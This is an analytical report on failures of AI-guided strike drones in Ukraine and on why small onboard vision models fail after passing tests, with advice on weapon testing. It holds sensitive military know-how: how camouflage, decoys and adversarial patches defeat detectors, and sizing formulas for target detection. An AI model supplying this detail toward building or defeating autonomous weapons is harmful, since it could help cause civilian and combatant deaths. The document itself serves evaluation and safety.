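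The claim also became stronger as others repeated it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the deaths as the first inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, says the drone "independently" selected and struck a gas station. According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall. Anyone using the database to count target-selection failures would be including this strike based on incorrect facts.

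### Was it an error of the model?

Nothing published shows that the model misidentified an object. The drone hit a wall, and nobody has suggested that its software mistook the wall for a propane tank. The drone may not have selected a target yet, since Kramer writes that it crashed while trying to navigate toward the station. If it hit the building before its camera had found the tanks, it was still on the part of the flight that humans had programmed, and the three people died because autonomous navigation failed.

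A missed aim point fits the evidence better. Kramer, Tom's Hardware and The Insider all report that the drone exploded short of its target, though all three rely on the same investigation. Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, reports that the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said on the day of the strike that the drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there. The two accounts are compatible if the wall stood at the edge of the grounds.

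It is unknown why the drone didn't avoid the building. It may have been unable to sense obstacles, or it may have been too low for the route. Satellite pictures taken from straight above show where a building is but not how tall it is. That would be a simple explanation, but it is only a guess.

There is also little reason to think that software led this drone to a civilian site that its operators had wanted to spare. Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centers, and that they didn't know why. Russia was attacking gas stations across the country at the time, mostly with ordinary drones. By early July it had destroyed more than 150 in three months with its larger Geran-2 drones, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026). Later that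 month the authorities' count of stations hit passed 200 (Savić, *Russia Destroys More Than 200 Petrol Stations, Cutting off Kharkiv-Poltava Route*, 2026).

According to DroneXL, the acting mayor of Zaporizhzhia gave CNN a count of 54 drone strikes on the city's gas stations, with four people killed, over the 24 days that ended on July 27. That period includes July 6, so this drone probably killed three of the four. If so, all the other hits together killed one person. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the drone might well have killed fewer people if it had reached the propane tanks instead of hitting the wall.

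The most likely explanation is that people sent an experimental weapon to a civilian site in an inhabited city, and a guidance failure then determined who died. A detector that recognized propane tanks perfectly would not have prevented the attack. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, believes that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them, which would mean they were testing the weapon on the city.

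### Older claims of autonomous killing

Many articles about autonomous weapons give an earlier date, 2020, for the first attack by a machine that chose its own target. They cite the use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, in Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, wrote in its 2021 report that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2. The panel added that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find". Newspapers took this to mean that a drone had found and attacked a person on its own.

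The panel's report doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target, though the panel may have been right. The report gave no date, place or victim for any such strike. It mentioned the weapon in the same sentence as remotely piloted aircraft, so a reader can't tell which of them hit the convoys. Wreckage proved that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but the wreckage would be the same whether a pilot steered the quadcopter into a truck or it found the truck on its own.

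The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said later in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had a clear interest in saying so, and it had earlier advertised the drone's machine learning and autonomous operation. The operator may also be able to push the button before the drone searches for a target, not only after it finds one. Data from a recovered Kargu-2 might have resolved the question, as the code from Zaporizhzhia partly did, but no one has published any.

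A Ukrainian claim is more specific but has hardly more support. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarizes a New Scientist article, reports that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut in about mid-2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal wrote in June 2026 that a drone manufacturer had "confirmed" the test. Two months later, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and treated it as unconfirmed. Treating it as unconfirmed is better, because a company that sells drones can't confirm its own claim.

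If the story is true, the drones did what their users told them to, and the fault lay in the instruction. "Everything they encountered" includes medics, soldiers trying to surrender and any civilian who had stayed behind. The commander would have been relying on none of them being there.

### Decoys, wrecks and debris

An attack on the wrong object is the failure that lawyers fear most, but it is surprisingly hard to find in the public record. Both armies use decoys and often hit the other side's, but these strikes usually tell us little about a model because decoys fool people too. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian reconnaissance drones spotted the copies. With target lock, a human picks the decoy and the software then works as intended. The mistake is clearly the software's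 only with target selection, and evidence of such a mistake would have to come from the drone's own records.

The Lancet drone that swerved into debris in January 2024 failed in a different way, because it had the right target and lost it. The Russians published footage, so outsiders could see the swerve but not what caused it. The Ukrainian commander Heorhii Volkov has described software mistaking the wrong objects for targets, saying that it takes shiny puddles for vehicles, but his remark doesn't include a date, the drone involved or the number of cases.

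*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (DW, 2026) reports a related weakness in the HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing. According to a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Black, the drone can identify targets on its own but cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed. A pilot who has to confirm each target can catch this mistake. Without that check, a drone could be wasted on a wreck or, worse, dive at rescuers gathered around it.

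### Helsing's disputed tests

The HX-2 is also the Western AI drone with the most detailed public record of problems. It weighs 12 kilograms and has an advertised range of up to 100 kilometers, and Germany is paying for thousands of Helsing's drones for Ukraine. In November 2025, a unit linked to Germany's Defense Ministry prepared a presentation on their performance, which Bloomberg later saw. Only 25 percent of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, according to the Kyiv Post. Three people blamed the catapult for the failed launches.

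The HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document submitted to the same ministry and described in Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt. The causes of the misses included unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky maneuvers, while Russian air defenses contributed little.

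With only 14 attempts, that result is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. It is also unclear whether the 14 include drones that never left the catapult. If those drones were excluded, and if the launch figure held for the same drones, only about 9 of every 100 that a crew set up would have hit anything.

These tests provide very little evidence about AI guidance, however, because it may not have been on board. According to the Kyiv Post, the presentation recorded that the drones lacked the AI components for midcourse guidance, terminal guidance and visual target acquisition, all of which the HX-2 was supposed to have. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), which draws on the same Bloomberg report, reports that only some of them were missing. If all of them were missing, the crews were flying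 an ordinary piloted drone, so it is unsurprising that jamming near the front cut their connection to it.

Helsing rejected most of this. Its spokesperson told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified". The company also denied the high rate of failed launches and called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights encouraging, according to UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*. Helsing said the HX-2's hit rate had consistently been close to 100 percent in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

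Both sets of figures could be accurate. The TFL-1 module did much worse in combat than in its trials, and the HX-2 may have too. The dispute over demand is harder to follow because the reports differ. Militarnyi quotes Helsing as saying that the unit that tested the drone had requested more than 1,000 more. In The Defense Post's version, the Ukrainian army had placed orders for more than 1,000. A unit's request is different from a government order, so Ukraine could have paused its orders while units kept asking for drones.

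DW's reporter later watched a crew near Pokrovsk try to fly one. The crew had picked the day for its clear weather, but the motor failed to start at first and the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. By the time it was in the air, clouds had moved in. The pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew gave up. The reporter was not there for the next deployment, when the crew hit a truck, but the crew had video of it from a reconnaissance drone. By then the software was picking out targets for the pilot to confirm, so either Helsing had added the missing parts or the presentation had been wrong.

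Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer a question about the current hit rate. That caution is reasonable for a new weapon, but it applies equally to the encouraging results. The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, was more positive. Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, had also started badly, but it hit more than 50 percent of its targets in the area after the company responded to complaints.

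### Anduril's crashes

Anduril, an American defense company, makes the Altius, a winged drone that can carry a warhead, and the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone that looks like a small helicopter. In November 2025, an Altius nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground during a US Air Force test in Florida, and a second one spiraled to the ground in another test, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Neither crash has a published cause. In January 2025, a Ghost X, the newer model of the Ghost, spun out of control near soldiers at an exercise in Germany, and Anduril blamed a rotor.

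The Ghost's record in Ukraine is more relevant to onboard autonomy. Anduril sent about 40 of them early in the war. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled to withstand Russian electronic warfare, and one with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt a flight plan.

Anduril's spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that everyone had trouble with jamming at the time. In a longer reply, the company admitted "we do fail … a lot", a phrase that appears in the headline of The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company conceded that both the Altius and the Ghost had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of 10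 to 15 percent. Anduril then redesigned the Ghost using feedback from Ukraine and says the new version met higher standards there and in US government jamming tests.

Much of this defense is fair. When a drone crashes on a test range in Florida, nobody is hurt and its makers learn something. But Anduril, which told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, did not give the results, and Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed. Without that number, the hours flown can't show that the failures are isolated.

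### The cases by type of failure

The table sorts the cases by five types of failure: wrong object, lost lock, navigation error, failure to detonate and human misuse. Navigation error includes cases where a drone missed its aim point because it flew into something on the way. Cases where a drone crashed or never launched for mechanical reasons fit none of the five types.

The evidence is "strong" where outsiders saw the failure or the maker admitted it, "moderate" where it comes from official findings or leaked documents that outsiders haven't confirmed, and "weak" where it comes from one interested party or a general remark. The ratings apply only to whether the failure happened. For example, there is better evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drone missed than that it had chosen a target.

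Strikes on the wrong object may be more common in the war than the few in the table suggest. Everyone at a launch site can see a drone fall off its catapult, but when a drone without a radio link strikes the wrong truck, its crew may never find out. The explosion also usually destroys the onboard computer, which held the evidence of what happened. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could show reporters two of these computers because the drones carrying them had failed to explode.

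| Case | Type of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026: operators sent it to a gas station | Human misuse | Moderate: Ukrainian officials' account, which fits a wider campaign |
| The same drone: hit a wall short of its target | Navigation error | Moderate: forensic team and officials, no published flight log |
| Other Molniyas tested in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Failure to detonate | Strong: reporters saw the debris of two |
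| Lancet, January 2024: swerved into debris | Lost lock | Strong for the swerve, weak for its cause |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | No failure shown | Weak: the UN panel described no specific autonomous strike |
| Quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, about 2024: told to destroy everything | Human misuse, if true | Weak: a manufacturer's claim |
| Ukrainian drones that took puddles for vehicles, by 2025 | Wrong object | Weak: one commander's general remark |
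| HX-2, front-line tests, 2025: failed launches and missed targets | Mostly mechanical and control faults | Moderate: leaked documents, which Helsing disputes |
| HX-2 near Pokrovsk, 2026: flight abandoned under cloud | Navigation error | Strong: a reporter was present |
| HX-2, 2026: cannot tell wrecks from live targets | Wrong object (a known weakness, no reported strike) | Moderate: a pilot who flies it |
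| Ghost, Ukraine, early in the war: struggled under jamming | Navigation error | Strong: four people, and Anduril conceded it |
| Altius, Florida, November 2025: two crashes | Unknown, no published cause | Strong for the crashes: an Air Force summary |

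## Why does a small model fail in the field after passing its tests?

Developers often take test pictures from the same places, cameras and weeks as the training pictures, so a model can score well and still do badly a month later on another road. Published research can't explain any particular failure in Ukraine, but it measures many of the ways a model can fall short of its test score. Most of the experiments use civilian traffic, small drones in the sky or everyday objects. The causes probably carry over to weapons, but the exact percentages won't.

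### Field images differ from training images

A detector learns whatever features separate the labeled objects from everything else in its training pictures, including coincidental ones. If nearly every tank in those pictures stands in the open in summer, a bare turret against dry ground helps raise the tank score. A tank under a net in winter shows neither feature. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift.

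Camouflage alone can cut a detector's score by a third. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, took a detector pretrained on several large image collections and trained it further on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. It reached a mean average precision of 86.6 on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling the types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine operates, so confusing them on the battlefield could lead to a strike on a friendly tank. Smoke and battle damage probably have a similar effect, because they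 also hide or remove parts of the vehicle.

Simulating weather has been easier than filming it. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added artificial snow, rain, fog, autumn colors and brightness changes to aerial pictures of cars, and an older detector's score fell from 56.2 to 34.2. Real fog may affect the detector more or less than artificial fog does.

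Thermal cameras help at night, but a detector trained on thermal images can do much worse on images from a new setting. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on three collections of thermal drone images. It scored 63.3 on new pictures from the same collections, 50.8 on a similar new collection, and 25.6 on a new collection filmed from 5 to 20 meters up. Most of the training pictures came from 80 meters or higher. When the team added real thermal pictures from the two new collections to the training, the scores on those collections rose to 67.5 and 52.3.

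Much of the loss had little to do with heat. Adding ordinary daylight pictures of the new scenes, converted to gray, recovered about half of the possible gain on the similar collection and almost a third on the low-altitude one. These pictures contain no thermal information, so they must have helped by showing the detector unfamiliar heights, angles and backgrounds. A strike drone passes through all these heights in a single dive, so a model trained on pictures from 100 meters might find the truck easily and then lose it just before impact.

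Changing the camera can also make a model less accurate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) used thermal video of the same small drones in flight, filmed by two cameras. On the second camera's pictures, a model trained on the first camera's pictures scored 45.9, while a model trained on the second camera's own pictures scored 69.0. On the first camera's pictures, the model trained on the second camera did almost as well as the one trained on the first. In one sequence, a camera seems to have adjusted its contrast automatically, and the detector lost a drone that was still plainly visible. A manufacturer that switches to a cheaper camera halfway through production may therefore need new tests, even if it hasn't changed the model.

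A thermal camera can also fail to distinguish a target from the ground when the two are at about the same temperature, which researchers call thermal crossover. Lenhard and colleagues' reference detector missed 65 percent of the drones under thermal crossover and 38 percent otherwise, though other differences between the scenes may explain some of that gap.

In a test, distribution shift appears as a gap between the model's scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. An overall average hides this gap if only a few of the test pictures are unfamiliar, so testers need a separate score for each season, camera and state of the target, using pictures from places that appear nowhere in the training data.

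### Too few pixels on the target

A camera with a 40-degree view covers a strip about 728 meters wide at a distance of 1 kilometer. If the image is 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers more than a meter. A 6-meter truck seen from the side is about 5 pixels long at that distance and 26 pixels long at 200 meters.

Common detectors divide the image into cells, and the finest cells are usually 8 pixels on a side. A target smaller than a cell gives the later layers very little information. The table lists the truck's size in the image, assuming it is 2.5 meters high, alongside the miss rates that Lenhard and colleagues measured for drones covering a similar number of pixels. The rates for trucks would be different, but the pattern is useful.

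| Distance to the truck | Size in the image | Drones of similar size that the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 5 × 2 pixels | 71% |
| 400 m | 13 × 5 pixels | 45% |
| 200 m | 26 × 11 pixels | 34% |
| 100 m | 53 × 22 pixels | 69% |

The last row is surprising, since a bigger target should be easier to detect. Lenhard and colleagues think the detector did poorly because at most 1 percent of the labeled drones were that large, which gave it very few examples to learn from. A weapon trained mainly on distant targets could have the same weakness at the end of its dive.

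A designer can work out how wide an image the weapon needs. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) uses the formula

image width in pixels = 2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle) × √(pixels needed on the target ÷ area of the target).

The truck's side has an area of 15 square meters. If the detector needs 256 pixels on it, where the 34 percent row begins, the image has to be about 3,000 pixels wide at 1 kilometer and about 600 at 200 meters. A narrower lens, with a 10-degree view, would put about four times as many pixels along the truck, but the camera would cover a strip only a quarter as wide and the drone might never find the road.

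People are harder to recognize than trucks. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) notes that a person in an aerial image can be as small as a few pixels. With the camera in this example, someone half a meter wide appears about 2 pixels wide at 200 meters. The weapon could therefore recognize a truck well before its software, or an operator watching the same video, could notice the people beside the truck.

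Testers can easily find this cause by plotting detection rate against distance. They miss it when they use close-up photographs or begin every run at a distance where the target already looks large in the image.

### Compression

Developers compress a model so that it runs fast enough on edge hardware. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely. A model usually trains with 32-bit numbers, and 8-bit storage allows only 256 values. If a layer's parameters lie between −1 and 1, those values are about 0.008 apart, and the software rounds each parameter to the nearest one. It often rounds the results that pass between layers too. To set the range for that rounding, developers run sample pictures through the model and measure how large the results get, a step called calibration. Pruning removes the parameters, or groups of them, that contribute least to the output.

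Both methods can do more harm to rare cases than to common ones. A group of parameters that matters only for ambulances contributes little on average, so it is likely to be pruned. Suppose a test contains 980 trucks and 20 ambulances. Before compression, the model recognizes 882 trucks and 16 ambulances, or 89.8 percent of the vehicles. Afterward it recognizes the same 882 trucks but only 8 ambulances, which is still 89.0 percent. Mean average precision gives each class equal weight, so it would reveal the loss, but only if ambulances had their own class. It would also hide a loss limited to one condition, such as trucks at dusk.

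Compression can reduce a model's accuracy more in rare conditions than in ordinary ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) compressed several image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without locating it, to 4 bits. One lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures but 5.6 points on pictures with severely altered contrast. ResNet50 lost almost nothing in either case, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, compared with 84 to 26 for the first model, so the method had left most of ResNet50 uncompressed.

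Compression can lower even the average score of a detector. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, compressed five sizes of one detector family to 8 bits and tested them on photographs of everyday objects. The smallest model's score fell from 40.5 to 33.3, while the largest model's fell from 55.1 to 52.0. Storing the numbers in 16 bits left the scores practically unchanged. Noise lowered the small model's score far more than compression did. Moderate noise in the pictures cut the compressed version's score by another 61 percent, to about 13, and the uncompressed version's by 59 percent, so compression had added little to the model's sensitivity to noise.

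Calibrating with noisy pictures clearly helped only the largest model in this experiment. Newer designs may lose less accuracy when compressed. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a widely used detector family, reports that the family's YOLO26 models keep nearly the same accuracy at 8 bits. A tester can check how compression affects a particular weapon's model by running the original and compressed versions on the same pictures and comparing the results for each class and condition.

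### Delay and heat

A drone flying at 30 meters per second travels 6 meters in the 200 milliseconds between light reaching its camera and its motors or control surfaces responding. The detector may account for only a small part of that delay. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* reports 18 to 20 milliseconds per frame for a small 8-bit detector on an older Jetson board, in which the drone would fly about 60 centimeters. The camera, tracker, flight software and motors add the rest.

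A drone that travels 6 meters during the delay may miss by less than that. If the truck is parked and the drone is already pointing at it, the delay hardly matters. If the truck is crossing the drone's path at 15 meters per second, the software steers toward a spot 3 meters behind it, half the truck's length. The software can correct for this by predicting where the truck will be, but the prediction fails if the driver brakes. Delay also makes a drone overcorrect. It keeps turning after it reaches the right heading, because the picture still shows the old error, and then has to turn back. Pictures taken during the last 6 meters come too late to affect the steering.

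Heat can slow the chip and lengthen the delay. A chip that has been running since launch is likely to be hottest near the end of the flight, when terminal guidance begins. If the time between frames doubles, the target moves twice as far between frames, and a tracker that searches only near the last position may lose it. There is little public data on how often this happens in strike drones. Moving air cools a drone in flight, so a long wait on the launcher in the sun may heat the chip more than the flight does.

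A short test on an open bench in a cool laboratory will show neither problem. The test has to last as long as a real mission, with the computer in its closed housing, and the tester should measure the whole system's delay at the end. The slowest frames matter more than the average because one long pause just before impact can cause a miss.

### Confident answers about unknown objects

Training a detector does not guarantee that it will give a low score to an object outside its list of classes. A combine harvester, for example, may get a high score as an armored vehicle if it has enough of the features that distinguish armored vehicles from cars.

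In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) describe a detector that had never learned to recognize giraffes and labeled one as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Raising the confidence threshold would hardly help against such an error.

Unknown objects that resemble a trained class are the most dangerous. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) sorted unknown objects by how similar they were to the trained classes. Detectors tended to overlook the dissimilar objects. They located the similar ones more easily but more often mistook them for a trained class. For a weapon looking for military trucks, the similar objects would be civilian trucks, buses and farm machinery, which are common near the front.

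Whether failing to detect an object is harmful depends on the object's role. A weapon that fails to detect a tractor won't attack it, but if the weapon is supposed to call off a strike when bystanders are near, failing to detect someone on a bicycle is a serious failure.

Lee and colleagues also propose a remedy, software that compares the features inside each box with the typical features of every trained class, then ranks the result against those of known objects in boxes of about the same size. The giraffe ranked at 0.002, meaning only about 0.2 percent of the known objects fitted their classes as badly. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of known from unknown objects, the method scored between 91.5 and 97.5. It needs no extra model, which makes it attractive for edge hardware. However, a designer who sets the alarm at 5 percent should expect the weapon to also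 reject about 5 percent of valid targets.

Those scores are probably less reliable than they look. They come from the standard benchmark for this problem, which Montoya and colleagues had already criticized because its supposedly unknown pictures contain people and other trained classes, and because it leaves out unknown objects that the detector overlooks. In one part of the benchmark, a detector reported nothing in 59 percent of the pictures. A weapon tester would do better to test on vehicles that are missing from the class list and likely to be on the road, and to count separately how many the detector flags as targets and how many it overlooks.

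### A tracker that slides onto a neighbor

With target lock, the tracker can drift off a correctly chosen target. Many trackers update the target's stored appearance as the view changes. If the box shifts slightly and takes in part of a neighboring vehicle, the stored appearance will include some of that vehicle too, which makes the next match more likely to shift further the same way. After a second or two, the tracker may be following the neighboring vehicle with high confidence, because that vehicle now matches the stored appearance.

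*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes nearby look-alikes as a major source of tracking failures. They do the most harm when the target briefly leaves the picture and comes back, after which the tracker often never recovers. Besides the most recent images, the paper's own tracker keeps some older ones that help tell the target from its look-alikes. This should help if the vehicles differ visibly, but two white vans of the same model can be told apart only by their positions and movement.

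The usual scores can hide such a failure almost completely. Suppose a tracker runs for 20 seconds at 30 frames per second and switches to the wrong vehicle in the last second. It followed the right vehicle in 570 of 600 frames, or 95 percent, but the drone hits the wrong one. Researchers therefore also count identity switches, in which a tracker confuses one object with another. *JitTrack* (2026) examines how well trackers on fast-moving drones tell objects apart as the camera shakes more. The essential record for target lock is simpler and shows which vehicle the operator chose and which one the drone hit, in runs where similar vehicles pass close together or disappear behind trees.

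### Navigation over snow, water and changed ground

Fresh snow or open water may have no features to match with the stored map, so the errors of visual odometry keep adding up. Water also makes those errors larger, because waves and reflections move and the software can mistake their movement for the drone's. If the error were 2 percent of the distance flown (an invented figure), 20 kilometers without a match would put the drone 400 meters off, which could place it over the next village.

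Matching the camera image to the wrong place on the map is more dangerous than finding no match. Plowed fields often look alike, and software that accepts the best available match will sometimes place the drone in the wrong one without any sign of error. *SASGeo* (2026) lists season, light, altitude and the age of the map among the reasons a camera image may differ from the stored picture. It proposes relying on roads, rivers, railways and building outlines, which often remain recognizable when colors change, and withholding a position whenever the evidence is ambiguous. Its test used only synthetic data, but withholding doubtful positions is sound, particularly for a weapon that has to stay inside a set area.

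War also changes the landmarks, as shelling destroys buildings and engineers cut new tracks across fields. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) points out that after a disaster, the stored heights of buildings and terrain may no longer match the map image. Heights matter most when the drone flies low. From 100 meters up, software that treats the ground as flat will place a 20-meter-high roof a quarter farther from the point directly below the drone than it really is, and will therefore misjudge the drone's position over a town.

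A successful summer flight over farmland with a recent map is weak evidence that the software will navigate well in other conditions. Testers can fly the same route in another season or with an old map and compare the software's estimated position with the true one. They should also record whether the software reported that it was lost.

### Decoys and adversarial patterns

A decoy copies the features that a detector uses to recognize the real object, so a detector that mistakes the decoy for that object is doing what its developers trained it to do. To make an adversarial pattern, someone instead uses a computer to search for a design that lowers or changes a model's scores. The result may look like colored noise to a person.

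Such patterns are very effective on screen and less predictable outdoors. Woo and Lee inserted two types into aerial pictures, then printed the patterns and filmed them with real cars from about 40 and 60 meters up. The type that worked best on screen cut the detector's confidence by 86 percent in the pictures but only by about 25 to 57 percent outdoors. The on-screen and outdoor figures come from slightly different measures, so the comparison is rough. The other type was weaker on screen and generally stronger outdoors, and its effect varied widely with the site and the light.

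The conditions favored the attacker, because Woo and Lee knew everything about the detector, a YOLOv3 that is several generations old, and designed the patterns against it. An enemy would seldom know a weapon's model so well, although capturing a drone with an unencrypted computer, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, would help. Retraining the model may also weaken a pattern that worked before. But random patterns, which require no knowledge of the model, also reduced the score, from 56 to between 20 and 40 depending on where they were placed. Part of the effect therefore came from changing how the scene looked.

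Disguising a military vehicle can also endanger civilians nearby. If the software selects its own target and a disguised truck scores lower than a civilian car beside it, the car may become the highest-scoring object in view. Testers would not notice this if they only counted how often the weapon misses the truck. They need to record what it targets instead, and to test outdoors with real objects, because results on a screen predict outdoor results poorly.

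### What a larger model would change

A model's small size contributes to some of these failures. In an experiment by Karimov and colleagues, the largest uncompressed detector lost 27 percent of its score on noisy pictures, while the smallest lost 59 percent. The largest also had a higher score to begin with, and larger models also scored higher on Ye and Kyrkou's Chinese street scenes.

The training pictures often matter more than the size of the model. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven detectors with between 3 and 44 million parameters on the same pictures, and their scores ranged from 65 to 76. When they trained one detector on five different sets of pictures and tested each version on the same videos, the scores ranged from 13 to 75. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the pictures, since some of the training sets suited the test very badly. It still suggests that a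 developer with a poor set of pictures should improve it before trying a larger model.

With few training pictures, a larger model may not help at all. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) used 180 training runs to compare five detectors that find rooftop solar panels in Madagascar. The smallest, with 2.6 million parameters, did about as well as any of the others, including one with 57 million. Sharper images helped far more than a bigger model. Ukrainian developers have a great deal of combat video, so larger models may help them more, though probably not for detecting vehicles that are new to the front.

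The table gives a judgment for each cause, assuming that the larger model runs on board and trains on the same pictures. The evidence is best for the first four rows.

| Cause | Would a larger model help? |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | Somewhat, especially with noise; better training pictures usually help more |
| Too few pixels | Hardly; the weapon needs a sharper image, a narrower view or a shorter distance |
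| Compression | Yes, but a larger model also needs more compression to fit |
| Delay and heat | No, it makes both worse |
| Unknown objects | Partly, if it separates similar objects better |
| Tracker drift | Partly, but not between identical vehicles, and a lower frame rate could cancel the gain |
| Poor navigation | Perhaps with changes of season; not over open water |
| Decoys and patterns | Perhaps against some patterns; not against a decoy that looks right in every respect |

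At 8 bits, Karimov and colleagues' largest detector took about seven times as long per picture as the smallest. If the same ratio held on the older Jetson board, the time per picture would rise from 18–20 milliseconds to roughly 130–140, and the drone would fly about 4 meters in that time.

Much larger models also make confident mistakes. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures and have billions of parameters, and *DASH* (2025) documents systematic errors in which they report objects that aren't there. Large models can still help check a small detector. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) gives a large vision model the name of the class a detector reported and rejects the detection if the large model can't find such an object in the same place. The combination rejected 5 percent of the detections it should have accepted, and nearly all of those rejections came from the detector's own errors.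 A cheap drone could hardly run such a model in flight, but developers could use it on the ground to search recorded video for the small model's mistakes.

Large models can also improve the training pictures. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto their photographs of uncovered vehicles. When these made up a quarter of the training pictures, the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no increase in the detector's size. Putting plain black bars across the photographs instead raised the score to 62.6, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. For multi-spectral camouflage, the edited pictures lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, probably because the image-editing model had been trained on too few examples of it. After the team trained that model on 14 pairs of pictures based on real examples, the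 score rose to 76.5.

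## How are these weapons tested before use?

A test program for these weapons should begin with cheap tests that cover thousands of scenes and end with expensive ones that resemble war. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of AI, but its rule for test evidence applies here too. Evidence supports a claim about a weapon in use only as far as the tested item, conditions, sampled cases and measurements match those in actual use. No single test matches on all four, so testers need several.

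Armies rarely publish their test programs in full, so this section uses an invented example, a fixed-wing drone that hunts military trucks. It runs an 8-bit detection model, navigates by camera, and selects its own target along 12 kilometers of supply road. If it finds no target within 25 minutes, it must disarm its warhead and land in an empty field.

### Writing down the limits

The buyer writes down the operating conditions before anyone collects a picture. For the truck hunter, these might be daylight from April to October, cloud no lower than 500 meters, two models of military truck, up to 300 civilian vehicles an hour, and jamming of both satellite signals and the control link. An entry such as "some civilian traffic" would be too vague for a tester to tell whether a trial had met it.

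The buyer also lists unacceptable outcomes, such as an attack on a civilian vehicle or an ambulance, or any attack off the road or after the 25 minutes. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement like this to the code that fulfills it. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK directive better known as JSP 936, says that this trace often can't be completed for a trained model. The developer has to show instead that the training method and the training pictures together meet the requirement.

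The stage that sets the test conditions gives no evidence about the drone, but it determines how to interpret all the later evidence. A manufacturer that removes dusk from the conditions raises the drone's score without improving the drone. This is legitimate only if commanders then don't fly it at dusk.

### Pictures the developer has never seen

Suppose the developer filmed two roads on eight days in June and has 40,000 labeled pictures. If a random tenth of them becomes the test set, nearly every test picture will closely match a training picture filmed a fraction of a second earlier. On this test, the detector finds 92 percent of the trucks. When testers film a third road in September, the detector finds 74 percent. The second figure is a better guide to how the detector will perform in new places, though it comes from only one road.

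*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's rulebook for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar scenes and have "no common instance" with the developer's data. This rule still allows near-identical images in both sets, because two frames filmed a fifth of a second apart are different instances.

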